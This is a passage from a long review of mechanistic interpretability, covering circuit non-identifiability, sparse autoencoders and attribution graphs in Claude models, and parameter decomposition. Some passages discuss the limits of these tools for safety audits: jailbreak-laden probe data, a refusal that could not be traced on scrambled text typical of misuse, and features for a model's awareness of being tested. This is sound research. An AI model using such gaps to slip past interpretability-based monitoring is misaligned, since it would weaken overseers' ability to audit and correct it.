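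These counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two different places as two explanations, and some of the 85 circuits presumably differ only by a superfluous connection. The task also has only four basic inputs, so it is easy for an explanation to fit them all. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. A language model uses its neurons for far more tasks, which may rule out many more candidates. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why. They found 3,209 working circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that recognizes handwritten digits, and preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the choice to one.

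Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found a further weakness in tests that swap activations. To apply such a test to a distributed representation, researchers train a map, usually linear, from the network's activations to the variables of an algorithm. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly mild assumptions any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs it. One assumption is that each layer's activations still determine the whole input. A complex enough map can then recover the input, compute the algorithm itself, and output activations that make the network give the same answer as the algorithm.

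They tried this on the indirect object task with Pythia models, which have between 31 million and 410 million weights. The proposed algorithm had one internal variable, for the order of the names. When the map was complex, even models with random weights, which had learned nothing, scored 100% on the test. With a linear map, only a fully trained model came close to a perfect score.

Sutter and colleagues also found that such a map failed when they tested it on names that were not in its training data. The third condition, which demands correct predictions in new situations, therefore rules out that map. Another remedy is to allow only linear maps, but this assumes that the network stores its information linearly, and some networks appear not to. The objection to trained maps applies less to the GPT-2 circuit because Wang and colleagues intervened on the model's own heads, without training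 a map.

### The difficulty of finding circuits

Suppose an investigator wants the smallest set of neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on one input. A network of 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ possible sets. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that this problem and many like it are NP-hard. Every known method for solving such problems can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network, and most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists. The difficulty remains even in networks with few layers. For many of these problems, it is also hard to find a circuit guaranteed to be close to the smallest.

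These results describe the worst case, and trained networks may be easier than the hardest networks anyone could construct. Adolfi and colleagues answer that researchers don't yet know enough about trained networks to count on this, and that the unreliable results of existing search methods suggest real difficulty.

They also show that a more modest goal is achievable. An investigator can switch off neurons one at a time until the output changes, then restore the last one. The remaining set is guaranteed to produce the original output and to contain at least one neuron it needs to do so, though it may also contain useless ones. This takes at most 100 steps for 100 neurons. It is enough for someone who only wants a place to intervene, but not for an auditor who needs to know that no other part of the network can produce the same behaviour.

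### Purposes and rules of inference

Some philosophers accept competing explanations. Williams and colleagues defend explanatory pluralism, the view that different decompositions can be right for different purposes. An investigator who wants to control a model's outputs may need different parts from one who wants to detect deception. Both should judge a decomposition by how well it supports prediction and intervention. On this view, Wang and colleagues were entitled to choose heads as their parts, and someone else could study the same behaviour through neurons or features.

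Pluralism deals well with explanations at different levels, but Méloux and colleagues deliberately kept the purpose and the level the same. They compare their result to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world differently but always make the same predictions, so physicists can use whichever is convenient. The explanations of the small network agree on the inputs and interventions that the researchers tested, but could disagree elsewhere. An auditor can accept several explanations of a model if they all agree about the behaviour in question. If one of them implies that the model is safe on untested inputs and another does not, the auditor needs further evidence to choose between them.

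*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* proposes explicit rules for gathering such evidence. One rule is to distinguish a part's causal relevance from its causal role. Switching a part off can show that it is relevant. To establish its role, experimenters should say in advance what operation the part performs, which later quantities should change when they disturb it, and which should stay the same. The experiment that separated names from positions in GPT-2 comes close to this standard.

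Another rule is to disturb the parts in different combinations to learn how they depend on each other. The paper's example is an experiment on mice that had to remember a planned movement during a short delay. Both halves of the brain showed activity that predicted the movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the delay ended. Either half could therefore keep the plan and restore it in the other, which nobody could have learned by silencing only one half.

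The paper also recommends looking for what stays the same across models and training runs. It cites evidence that the algorithm a circuit carries out can stay fairly stable while the heads involved change, so researchers may be able to agree on the algorithm even if they can't agree on its location. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, consider the effort to understand language models practically doomed if similar networks do not develop similar circuits. The evidence from the GPT-2 family is mixed. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger version, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads acting directly on the answer, but some of them did not attend to the names.

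## Sparse features and attribution graphs in Claude models

Wang and colleagues used attention heads as their parts because these are built into GPT-2's design. But if the superposition hypothesis is right, a network's natural parts are directions among its activations, and researchers can't identify those directions from its design. They usually find them with a second network, called a sparse autoencoder. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied this tool to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. In 2025, many of the same researchers used a related tool to trace how such parts work together in another Anthropic model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

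### A dictionary of directions

A sparse autoencoder takes the activation x on one token at one place in a model, such as the residual stream halfway through, and rewrites it as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary.

1. The encoder gives each dictionary entry a strength, fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ). Here eᵢ is a list of weights, bᵢ is a constant, and the dot stands for the overlap between two lists.
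2. Most of the strengths come out as zero, so only a few entries are active.
3. The decoder adds up the directions dᵢ of the active entries, each multiplied by its strength. The reconstruction is x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where c is a constant list.
4. Training adjusts all these weights and constants to reduce a loss, averaged over many tokens:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second term penalizes each active entry in proportion to its strength, and λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. Without the length ‖dᵢ‖, training could reduce the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long. Training doesn't specify what each entry should represent, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each one responds to.

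The triangle of French, chess and law is a convenient test case. Suppose the dictionary has exactly those three directions, the encoder weights equal those directions, the constants are zero, and λ is 0.1.

| Text | Activation | Active entries | Reconstruction | Squared error | Sparsity charge | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | French 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| French, about chess | (0.5, 0.87) | French 0.5, chess 0.5 | (0.25, 0.43) | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

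An encoder that read both features in the second text at full strength would remove the error, but the sparsity penalty would rise to 0.20. Training can reach a lower loss by adding a fourth entry for French text about chess, with the direction (0.5, 0.87). This entry alone rebuilds the activation exactly, for a loss of 0.10. (The encoder can keep the four entries apart if each one's weights are twice its direction and its constant is −1.) The network in this example represents only French, chess and law, but the loss is lower for a dictionary that includes a part the network doesn't have. Researchers usually call dictionary entries features, which assumes that each entry matches something the network represents.

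### The features of Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on Sonnet's middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. In each dictionary, an average of fewer than 300 entries were active per token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance, meaning their squared error was at most 35% of the error from always guessing the average activation. About 65% of the entries in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million that were.

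Many entries had a clear meaning. One responded most strongly to the Golden Gate Bridge, in Chinese, Russian and Greek as well as English. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the dictionary on text alone. Another responded to errors in computer code. It was active on a division by zero, and on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in English walking directions.

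To test whether Sonnet used these directions, the researchers steered it, which means fixing an entry's strength at a chosen value while the model runs. When they set the code error entry to three times its normal maximum, Sonnet produced an error message for code that had no errors. When they set it to a large negative value, Sonnet responded to code with a real bug by giving the output that the corrected code would have produced. Turning up a third entry, which responded to functions that add numbers, made Sonnet give 3 as the result of a function that multiplies 1 by 2. With the bridge entry at ten times its maximum, Sonnet described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

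These experiments are good evidence that the directions matter, because the researchers named the entries from the text that activated them, then correctly predicted their effects elsewhere. But the experiments used strengths of three to ten times the maximum, which never occur in normal use, so the results show less about what an entry does at ordinary strengths. Weak activations also matched the names less well than strong ones, and the researchers had trouble measuring cases where a concept is present but its entry does not activate.

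In the smallest dictionary, 82% of entries had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in any earlier layer, so they were not simply copies of individual neurons. Randomly chosen entries were also easier to interpret than randomly chosen neurons. Entries therefore come clearly closer than neurons to meeting the first condition, that investigators can find distinct parts and state what each does.

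### Splitting, instability and missing concepts

It is less clear how distinct the parts are. The 1-million-entry dictionary had one entry for San Francisco, the 4-million-entry dictionary had two, and the largest had eleven, each more specific. This is called feature splitting, and it means there is no obvious dictionary size at which to stop. A related problem is absorption, in which a specific entry takes over cases that belong to a general one. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) gives the example of an entry for American cities other than New York and Los Angeles.

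The dictionary also depends on the random numbers used to start training, so two teams could train dictionaries of the same size on the same activations and get different sets of parts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists this instability among the known failures of sparse autoencoders, along with duplicate entries. Pluralists such as Williams and colleagues can accept different decompositions for different purposes, but the two teams' dictionaries would differ only by chance.

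Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but Templeton and colleagues found entries for only about 60% of them in even their largest dictionary. Common concepts were much more likely to have an entry than rare ones. From this, they estimated that finding an entry for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would require about a billion working entries. The dictionary might still represent a rare concept by combining several entries, as "large city, not a capital" and "in New York State" together identify New York City.

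Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much worse a model predicts text without the part of its activations that a dictionary leaves unexplained. They trained a dictionary of 16 million entries on GPT-4 and replaced the activations at one layer with their reconstructions. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute. Prediction improves slowly with compute, so the rise in loss is smaller than the 10% figure suggests. Still, replacing the activations at a single layer removed much of the improvement from the last 90% of training. The fourth condition, that little is left unexplained, clearly fails.

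### A comparison with simple classifiers

An incomplete dictionary could still be useful. In 2025 a team at Google DeepMind (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues) tested this by trying to detect harmful intent in users' requests to a Gemma 2 model. The simplest method is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, using weights learned from labelled examples, and compares it with a threshold. The team compared linear probes with probes that could use only a few dictionary entries. They expected the dictionary probes to work better on unfamiliar requests, because a probe restricted to meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the examples.

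They trained on 4,046 requests, some with added jailbreaks (text meant to get around a model's refusals), and tested on 3,850 requests from other sources, with new jailbreaks. They also made some harmless requests look harmful, for example by asking the model only to repeat harmful-looking text in capitals.

The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A probe using a single dictionary entry could not fit even the training examples. Probes with about 20 entries fitted them and did well on similar requests, but were distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Further training of the dictionary on conversations closed only about half the gap. Linear probes that used the reconstructed activations also did significantly worse on unfamiliar requests, which suggests that the dictionary had lost information about harmful intent.

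The dictionary did help the team find and remove accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as endings in brackets. Removing them helped the linear probes that the dictionary was being compared with. Smith and colleagues concluded that sparse autoencoders were useful for exploring data and puzzling behaviour but unlikely to transform the field, and they made research on improving them a lower priority.

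Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that the experiment did not test whether the dictionary decomposes activations well. He argued that even a perfect decomposition might not make sparse probes better on unfamiliar data. In the same discussion, another reader suggested that a model's concept of harm may differ slightly from the one used to label the data. If so, a probe trained on the labels would have an unfair advantage, and a fairer test would compare how well each method predicts the model's behavior, such as whether it refuses.

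A member of the DeepMind team replied that several other practical uses had failed too, and that good uses for such a promising method should not be so hard to find. He said a narrow loss would not have worried him, but a large gap implied that the dictionary lacked the right concept. This reply is convincing about detecting harm, but it doesn't fully answer the objection about decomposition, because the model may have no single concept of harmful intent for a dictionary to capture. The result for reconstructed activations is harder to dismiss, since it does not depend on using only a few dictionary entries.

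Marks sees a better use where nobody has labelled data that separates a good reason from a bad one. In earlier work, he and his colleagues took a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies, relying partly on gender, and removed that reliance by deleting the dictionary entries that people judged to be about gender. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too. Marks concluded that the task had been easier than he thought, but not that the idea was wrong. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* discusses another study, in which linear classifiers did better on average. It likewise allows that some future form of sparse autoencoder might be useful, but says that current ones are not great.

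### Dictionaries with random directions

Because nobody knows a language model's true features, researchers judge dictionaries by indirect tests. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked whether those tests can distinguish a good dictionary from a bad one.

The first test used artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. Each of four sparse autoencoder designs had the correct number of entries and the correct sparsity. When all the features were equally common, three designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features; one recovered 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, which allows only a fixed number of active entries on each input, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, the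 best design recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. All four still explained 71% of the variance.

They then trained dictionaries on real activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, including some dictionaries with parts fixed at random. In one version, the directions could move during training but had to keep an overlap of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. These dictionaries explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for normal ones of the same design. One language model then described each entry, and another used the description to predict where the entry would be active. These predictions scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for normal dictionaries. The constrained dictionaries also matched normal ones on a test of editing facts, which checks whether changing some entries can make a model place Paris in Japan without changing the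 language Parisians speak.

This version is less random than it sounds. A direction that overlaps its random starting point by 0.8 can be 0.8 times that starting direction plus 0.6 times any perpendicular direction learned in training. Two random directions in the smaller Gemma model's 2,304 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves plenty of room for learning. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the explained variance fell to 58% and the editing score fell from over 0.7 to about 0.6, so training does find better directions than random ones. But on a test that picks the single best entry for a concept, such as the topic of a news story, the completely fixed directions did as well as trained ones at one level of sparsity. With tens of thousands of entries, some will match a given concept by luck.

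Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders. They also noticed that the directions in ordinary dictionaries stay near their random starting points while the loss falls. If that is typical, it would help explain why different training runs give different dictionaries.

### Transcoders and the replacement model

A sparse autoencoder describes what is present at one point in a model, but not how the model gets from there to the next point. A transcoder addresses this by imitating a calculation. It receives the input to a block of neurons and learns to predict the block's output, again using a few entries from a large dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's neurons and of all later layers'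 neurons. With xˡ for the residual stream at layer l, the features' strengths aˡ and the predicted output ŷˡ are

aˡ = JumpReLU(Eˡ xˡ)

ŷˡ = D¹→ˡ a¹ + D²→ˡ a² + … + Dˡ→ˡ aˡ

The weight matrices E and D are the encoder and decoder. JumpReLU leaves values above a threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Training reduces the sum of the squared error in every layer's predicted output and a penalty for active features.

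A replacement model uses these features in place of all the original model's neurons but keeps its attention heads. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on a small 18-layer language model, using 10 million features. On varied text, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's 50% of the time. They excluded tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with at least 80% confidence, so the test left out the easiest cases. The 50% figure does not apply to Claude 3.5 Haiku, for which they used 30 million features. Haiku's reconstruction error was 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the small model.

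A replacement that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor guide to any particular answer. The researchers therefore built a separate, corrected version for each prompt they studied:

1. They added error terms. At every layer and token, an error term supplies the difference between what the original neurons produced and what the features produced.
2. They froze the attention pattern, so each head attends to the same tokens as in the original run, in the same proportions. They also froze the numbers by which the model rescales its residual stream.

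The corrected version reproduces the original's output exactly, but the error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the explanation is right. The benefit is that the input to each feature becomes a plain sum, in which each earlier feature contributes its strength multiplied by a fixed weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature for Texas has strength 2 and a weight of 0.6 toward a feature that promotes the word "Austin". A feature that promotes capitals in general has strength 3 and a weight of 0.3, and an error term adds 0.4. The "Austin" feature receives 1.2 + 0.9 + 0.4, or 2.5, and the error term's 16% share of that is unexplained.

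An attribution graph is a diagram of these contributions, with features, input tokens, error terms and possible outputs as its nodes. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. A program removes those that matter little to the output, typically leaving about a tenth of the nodes. Researchers then manually group features with similar meanings.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

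Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". Haiku might work out the state first, or it might have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin. The simplified graph contains these steps:

1. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas.
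2. Features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. Lindsey and colleagues label it "say a capital".
3. The Texas group and the "say a capital" group both activate a "say Austin" group, which raises the score of "Austin".
4. The Dallas features also raise the score of "Austin" directly.

According to the graph, then, Haiku uses both methods at once.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by changing activations in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas and "say Austin" features weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "capital" features, "say a capital" weakened and Texas hardly changed. Suppressing "say a capital" made Haiku give answers that were not capitals.

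They also ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a matching graph, with features for California and Sacramento. When they suppressed the Texas features in the original Dallas prompt and switched on the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence than an ablation, because the explanation predicted a specific new answer and not just a failure. At least for this prompt, it shows the features' role as well as their relevance. Swapping in places that were not American states sometimes worked too, but required a stronger intervention.

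But the test is coarser than the graph because the researchers changed whole groups of features at once. They suppressed features by setting them to negative values, which do not occur naturally. In the small model, they also chose the range of layers where the change had the largest effect. Their technique holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so changes in features before that layer agree with the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely mainly on the changes in Haiku's answers, which confirm the step through Texas but do not measure how much the direct route from Dallas contributes.

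The full graph has many more nodes than this account describes. One is a late feature that lowers the score of "Austin" just when "Austin" is likely. Lindsey and colleagues often saw such features and suspect that they regulate the model's confidence. Wang and colleagues made the same guess about the negative name movers in GPT-2.

### Where attribution graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even for those prompts, their accounts capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The published cases are successes chosen from that quarter, so they show that certain mechanisms exist but not how common they are.

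The frozen attention pattern causes many of the failures. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that is active on the correct option, but did not show how Haiku identified that option. That computation determined where the attention heads attended, and the graph treats the attention pattern as fixed. A graph of the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 would have the same gap, since the circuit's main steps direct the name movers' attention away from "John". A graph would show Haiku or GPT-2 copying "Mary" but not why. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) presented a method that explains attention patterns through pairs of features and adds the result to the graphs.

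Error terms cause other failures. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku, in scrambled capitals, for password-stealing software. Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from. This is a problem for auditors because the transcoder is least accurate on unusual text, which people trying to misuse a model often write.

The graphs also show only active features, although a model's answer can depend on a feature that stayed off. For example, Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer a question. They are on by default, and recognizing a famous name switches them off. To explain why Haiku invented an answer, researchers need to know what switched these features off, and they have to guess which of the millions of inactive features to add to the graph.

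Researchers can rarely check the names they give to features as thoroughly as they can in arithmetic, where they can run every sum of two numbers below 100. On 36 + 59, Haiku works out the last digit and the approximate size of the answer separately and then combines them. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, so the tens digit stayed the same. But they had named the features from ordinary examples of text, and when they checked those names against all 10,000 sums, they found numerous mistakes. In one case, they had thought a feature responded to any sum ending in 5, when it responded specifically to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect names to be even less reliable in vaguer areas, such as the many shades of refusal.

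A transcoder can also produce the right result through a different mechanism from the model's. On a prompt about Copenhagen, a version with a separate transcoder for each layer showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another over many layers. The cross-layer version replaced this chain with features in the first layer, which is easier to read but may not be what the model does. To test for such differences more generally, Ameisen and colleagues made the same small change in the original model and in its corrected replacement. One layer later, the effects had a similarity of about 0.8, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, and the discrepancies grew with each further layer. On the third condition, then, the replacement predicts local effects fairly well but distant ones badly.

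An explanation that covers all prompts would need the weights between features, which are the same for every prompt. But features that are never active together can have large weights between them, and these interference weights hide the meaningful ones. Ameisen and colleagues got a clear general picture of addition by keeping only the features active on sums, but elsewhere they mostly found the connections hard to understand.

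Lindsey and colleagues warn against relying on these methods for safety audits. Their method might find a dangerous mechanism by luck, but there is a "very significant likelihood" that it would miss one. They write that finding nothing wrong would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

### Use in 2026

Both tools remain in use. In May 2025 Anthropic released *circuit-tracer*, a library for making attribution graphs of models whose weights are public (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Researchers can also use it to set features to chosen values and see how the output changes.

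Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) describes how the company uses sparse autoencoders on its own models. Researchers start with a transcript in which a model did something worrying and look for important features that were active at the time. Some represent distress or awareness of being tested. They can then use the features to monitor other transcripts or build an attribution graph of the behaviour. The researchers are no longer trying to list everything in the model, so a missing feature does less harm. This fits the DeepMind team's view that sparse autoencoders are best for exploration.

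The amount of material is still a problem, because a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about grammar or particular words. A team in Anthropic's fellowship programme tried averaging the activations over a whole turn and training a dictionary on the averages. In one example, an AI assistant wrongly answered 95 when asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest features in an ordinary dictionary were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest feature in the new one was about incorrect answers to number puzzles.

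When the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 which set of features described a turn more completely, it chose the averaged features 77% of the time. But averaged features were worse for telling turns apart. Sonnet 4.6 used them to pick the right turn out of ten 74% of the time, compared with 95% for ordinary features, which often include exact words from the text.

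## Splitting the weights of a small language model

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders explain a model through a second network, which may not work the way the model does. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem with a form of parameter decomposition, which splits the model's own weights into a sum of pieces called parameter components. Adding up any selection of these components gives a possible set of weights for the same network. A transcoder, by contrast, can have many more units than the layer it imitates, so it can compute things the layer could not. Another reason to study the weights is that a developer would have to change them to repair a model.

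To test the method, the team, led by researchers at the company Goodfire, trained a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. About 28 million of these weights are in the 24 matrices that make up the layers. The team did not split the other weights, which convert tokens to numbers and back.

### Pieces that read and write

A weight matrix turns one list of numbers into another. The simplest kind of piece, a rank-one matrix, has a read direction v and a write direction u. It takes the overlap between the input and v, and outputs u multiplied by that number. If v is (1, 2) and u is (0, 2), the input (3, 1) has an overlap of 5 and the output is (0, 10). The whole matrix is the sum of its pieces,

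W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

where Δ is a remainder that training keeps small.

The same matrix can be written as a sum in many ways. For example, the matrix that copies two numbers unchanged is the sum of two pieces, one for each coordinate. It is also two-thirds of the sum of three pieces, one for each direction in the triangle of French, chess and law. The weights alone give no reason to prefer three pieces to two, so the method also uses information about which pieces the network needs on real text.

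A second network, trained along with the pieces, gives each piece an importance g between 0 and 1 for each token. The training program then multiplies every piece by some number between its g and 1, runs the altered model, and compares its output with the original's. A piece with importance 1 always stays whole, while one with importance 0 can be missing, present or anything in between. Training reduces a weighted sum of five quantities:

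1. the change in the output when a search program chooses the multipliers to do as much damage as it can;
2. the change in the output when the multipliers are random;
3. the total importance of the pieces, so that few count as necessary on any token;
4. an extra charge for pieces that are important on many tokens, which encourages training to split up a piece that does several jobs;
5. the size of the remainder Δ.

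### Two pieces that cancel

The first two quantities make this a harder test than removing all the unimportant pieces at once. Bushnaq and colleagues justify the harder test with a case in which two pieces cancel each other out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that piece A adds 3 to the score of the right answer, piece B subtracts 3, and the rest of the model contributes 2.

| Pieces kept | Score |
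|---|---|
| A and B | 2 |
| Neither | 2 |
| A only | 5 |
| B only | −1 |

An experimenter who removed A and B together would see no change and conclude that neither matters. But if unimportant pieces must be removable in any combination, both count as important. Removing parts together is misleading here, whereas the problem with the backup heads in GPT-2 came from removing them one at a time.

The stricter test also rules out explanations that only store the model's outputs. Someone could invent one piece for each training sentence, chosen so that this piece alone gives the model's output on that sentence, and add a final piece to make the total equal the original weights. Keeping only the "important" piece would then reproduce every output, although the pieces had nothing to do with how the model works. These pieces would fail the stricter test because switching on a random selection of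 the others would ruin the output.

### How much of the model the pieces capture

The team allowed for 38,912 pieces, and training put 9,972 of them to use. On an average token, 205 had an importance above zero. The pieces that the model needs for one token are therefore about 2% of those in use, but they do not reproduce its predictions very well:

| Version of the model | Loss | Share of training compute recovered |
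|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces reduced at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Important pieces only | 2.94 to 3.02 | 8% to 12% |

The last column gives the point in training at which the original model predicted text equally well. The last row gives a range because the result depends on how the team treated pieces of intermediate importance. A loss of 2.71 means that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of 6.7%, and a loss of 3.02 means 4.9%. The dictionary for GPT-4 recovered 10%, but it replaced the activations at only one layer, whereas these pieces replace every matrix in every layer. This is progress on the fourth condition, though much remains unexplained.

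Deliberately chosen combinations of unimportant pieces do more damage. After 20 steps of searching for harmful combinations, the altered model's output diverged from the original's by 0.83. After 80 steps the divergence was 3.8, and after 320 it was 40. If the original model were certain of the next token, a divergence of 0.83 would mean that the altered model gave that token a probability of 44%, and a divergence of 40 would mean a probability of practically zero.

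Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this, but not complete robustness. Suppose that 1,000 unimportant pieces each move a score by 0.01, half of them up and half down. Removing a random half of the pieces typically shifts the score by about 0.16, but removing exactly those that push it up lowers it by 5. Nobody would find that combination by accident, and researchers might have to label nearly every piece important to make a decomposition robust to it. The team suggests requiring robustness only to the removals that people would realistically make. It does not know how much robustness researchers need to combine explanations of single inputs into an explanation of the whole model, as the third condition requires.

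The pieces do better on the first condition. Parameter decomposition seems to avoid feature splitting. When the team raised the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (counted slightly differently from the figure above), while the number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. Another test measured how easily a language model could spot the odd one out among texts that activate the same part. The pieces did about as well as transcoder features once the team ignored pieces with an importance below 0.1.

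### Jobs shared between attention heads

Pieces of an attention layer can extend over several heads. A head computes a query from the current token and a key from each token it could attend to, and it attends most to the tokens whose keys overlap most with the query. Since the matrices that produce queries and keys are sums of pieces, the attention score is a sum of contributions from pairs of pieces.

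In the model's second layer, one such pair makes several heads attend to recent tokens. One of these heads devotes about 60% of its attention to the previous token, and a study that treated heads as the model's parts would probably attribute this behaviour to that head. When the team removed the pair's query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had been attending to them. Removing any other query piece had no visible effect on this behaviour.

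A second pair connects verbs such as "is" and "seems" with an earlier "it". The query piece responds strongly to most of these verbs, but usually has high importance only if "it", "there" or "here" came before. This detector is crude and sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

### Six pieces or 150

The researchers also looked for the pieces behind individual predictions. After "The princess lost", their model gives "her" a probability of 59%. They first searched for the smallest set of pieces that still predicts "her" with everything else removed, and found six, which form two paths. One path carries information about the princess's sex to the word "lost" through the last layer's attention heads. The other detects the verb and raises the score of pronouns. These six pieces alone give "her" a probability of 90%, and they also work if "lady" replaces "princess".

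This explanation is incomplete because the six pieces omit whatever normally keeps the rest of the model from predicting something else. When a search program chose which of the other pieces to switch back on, the probability of "her" fell below 0.05%. When the team repeated the original search and required the prediction to survive such interference, it found 150 pieces. Even then, the worst interference lowered the probability to 44%. The team traced only the main paths among the 150 pieces and did not try to understand the rest.

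Bushnaq and colleagues believe the same problem affects much of the research on circuits, because most studies remove everything outside the circuit in one fixed way. The six pieces do better than the full model, which should be a warning, because a faithful account of the model would also reproduce its uncertainty about "her".

### Editing the model by hand

If researchers know what a piece reads and writes, they should be able to change the model's behaviour by rewriting that piece. The team found six pieces in one matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly respond to the same character elsewhere. They changed one piece's write direction so that it strongly promotes the letter "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, as intended.

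For comparison, the team used a common technique called LoRA to train small additions to the same matrix for the same job. With 10 training examples, LoRA caused less unwanted change than the hand edit in the text around emoticons but more elsewhere. With 947 examples, it caused less in both. The team still successfully predicted the hand edit's effect from knowledge of a part, as a clock repairer would, but acknowledges choosing a task for which the model had conveniently specialized parts.

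It is unclear how well the method works on larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applied it to single matrices in three of them. When tested on the pieces it found in the 2-billion-weight version of Gemma 2, a language model could pick the odd text out of five only 20% of the time, no better than guessing. It managed 62% with pieces from a rival method, which ties each piece to a feature of the activations and trains the pieces to reproduce the matrix's output directly. The rival method's designers made this comparison. They also dropped the requirement that unimportant pieces be removable in any combination, after finding that it had mixed or harmful effects, so their pieces are easier to name but less protected against the cancellation problem. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) instead saves computation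 by looking only for the pieces a model uses on a chosen set of data.

### Interference weights

Even when split into the right parts, a network may be hard to understand because of interference weights, the purposeless connections that overlapping directions create. In the triangle, suppose training makes French text promote the word "le" through a piece that reads the French direction. Text about chess has an overlap of −0.5 with that direction, so the same piece makes chess text suppress "le" half as strongly as French text promotes it.

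In August 2026, Turner, Wu and Batson measured interference weights in a trained transformer for the first time, in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. The Anthropic model has one layer and 2.9 million weights. They used a transcoder to divide its block of neurons into features, then calculated the direct effect of every token and position on every feature and every possible output, and of every feature on every output. They also calculated the effects that pass through attention. This gave about 331 million connections, or virtual weights.

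One example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which the model processes in fragments. After "IN" it correctly predicts "E". Yet the strongest direct connection from "IN" to any output promotes "utions", a fragment that never follows "IN" in the training data. Other parts of the model normally outweigh this connection, but whenever it does affect the output, it makes the prediction worse.

The researchers therefore also scored each connection by its effectiveness, which is how much it changes the output probabilities, and its helpfulness, which is how much the loss rises without it. The connection to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the best ones from "IN", which lead to plausible endings in capitals. Size is not always misleading, though, since the largest connections for a feature that responds to Chinese text were sensible and helpful.

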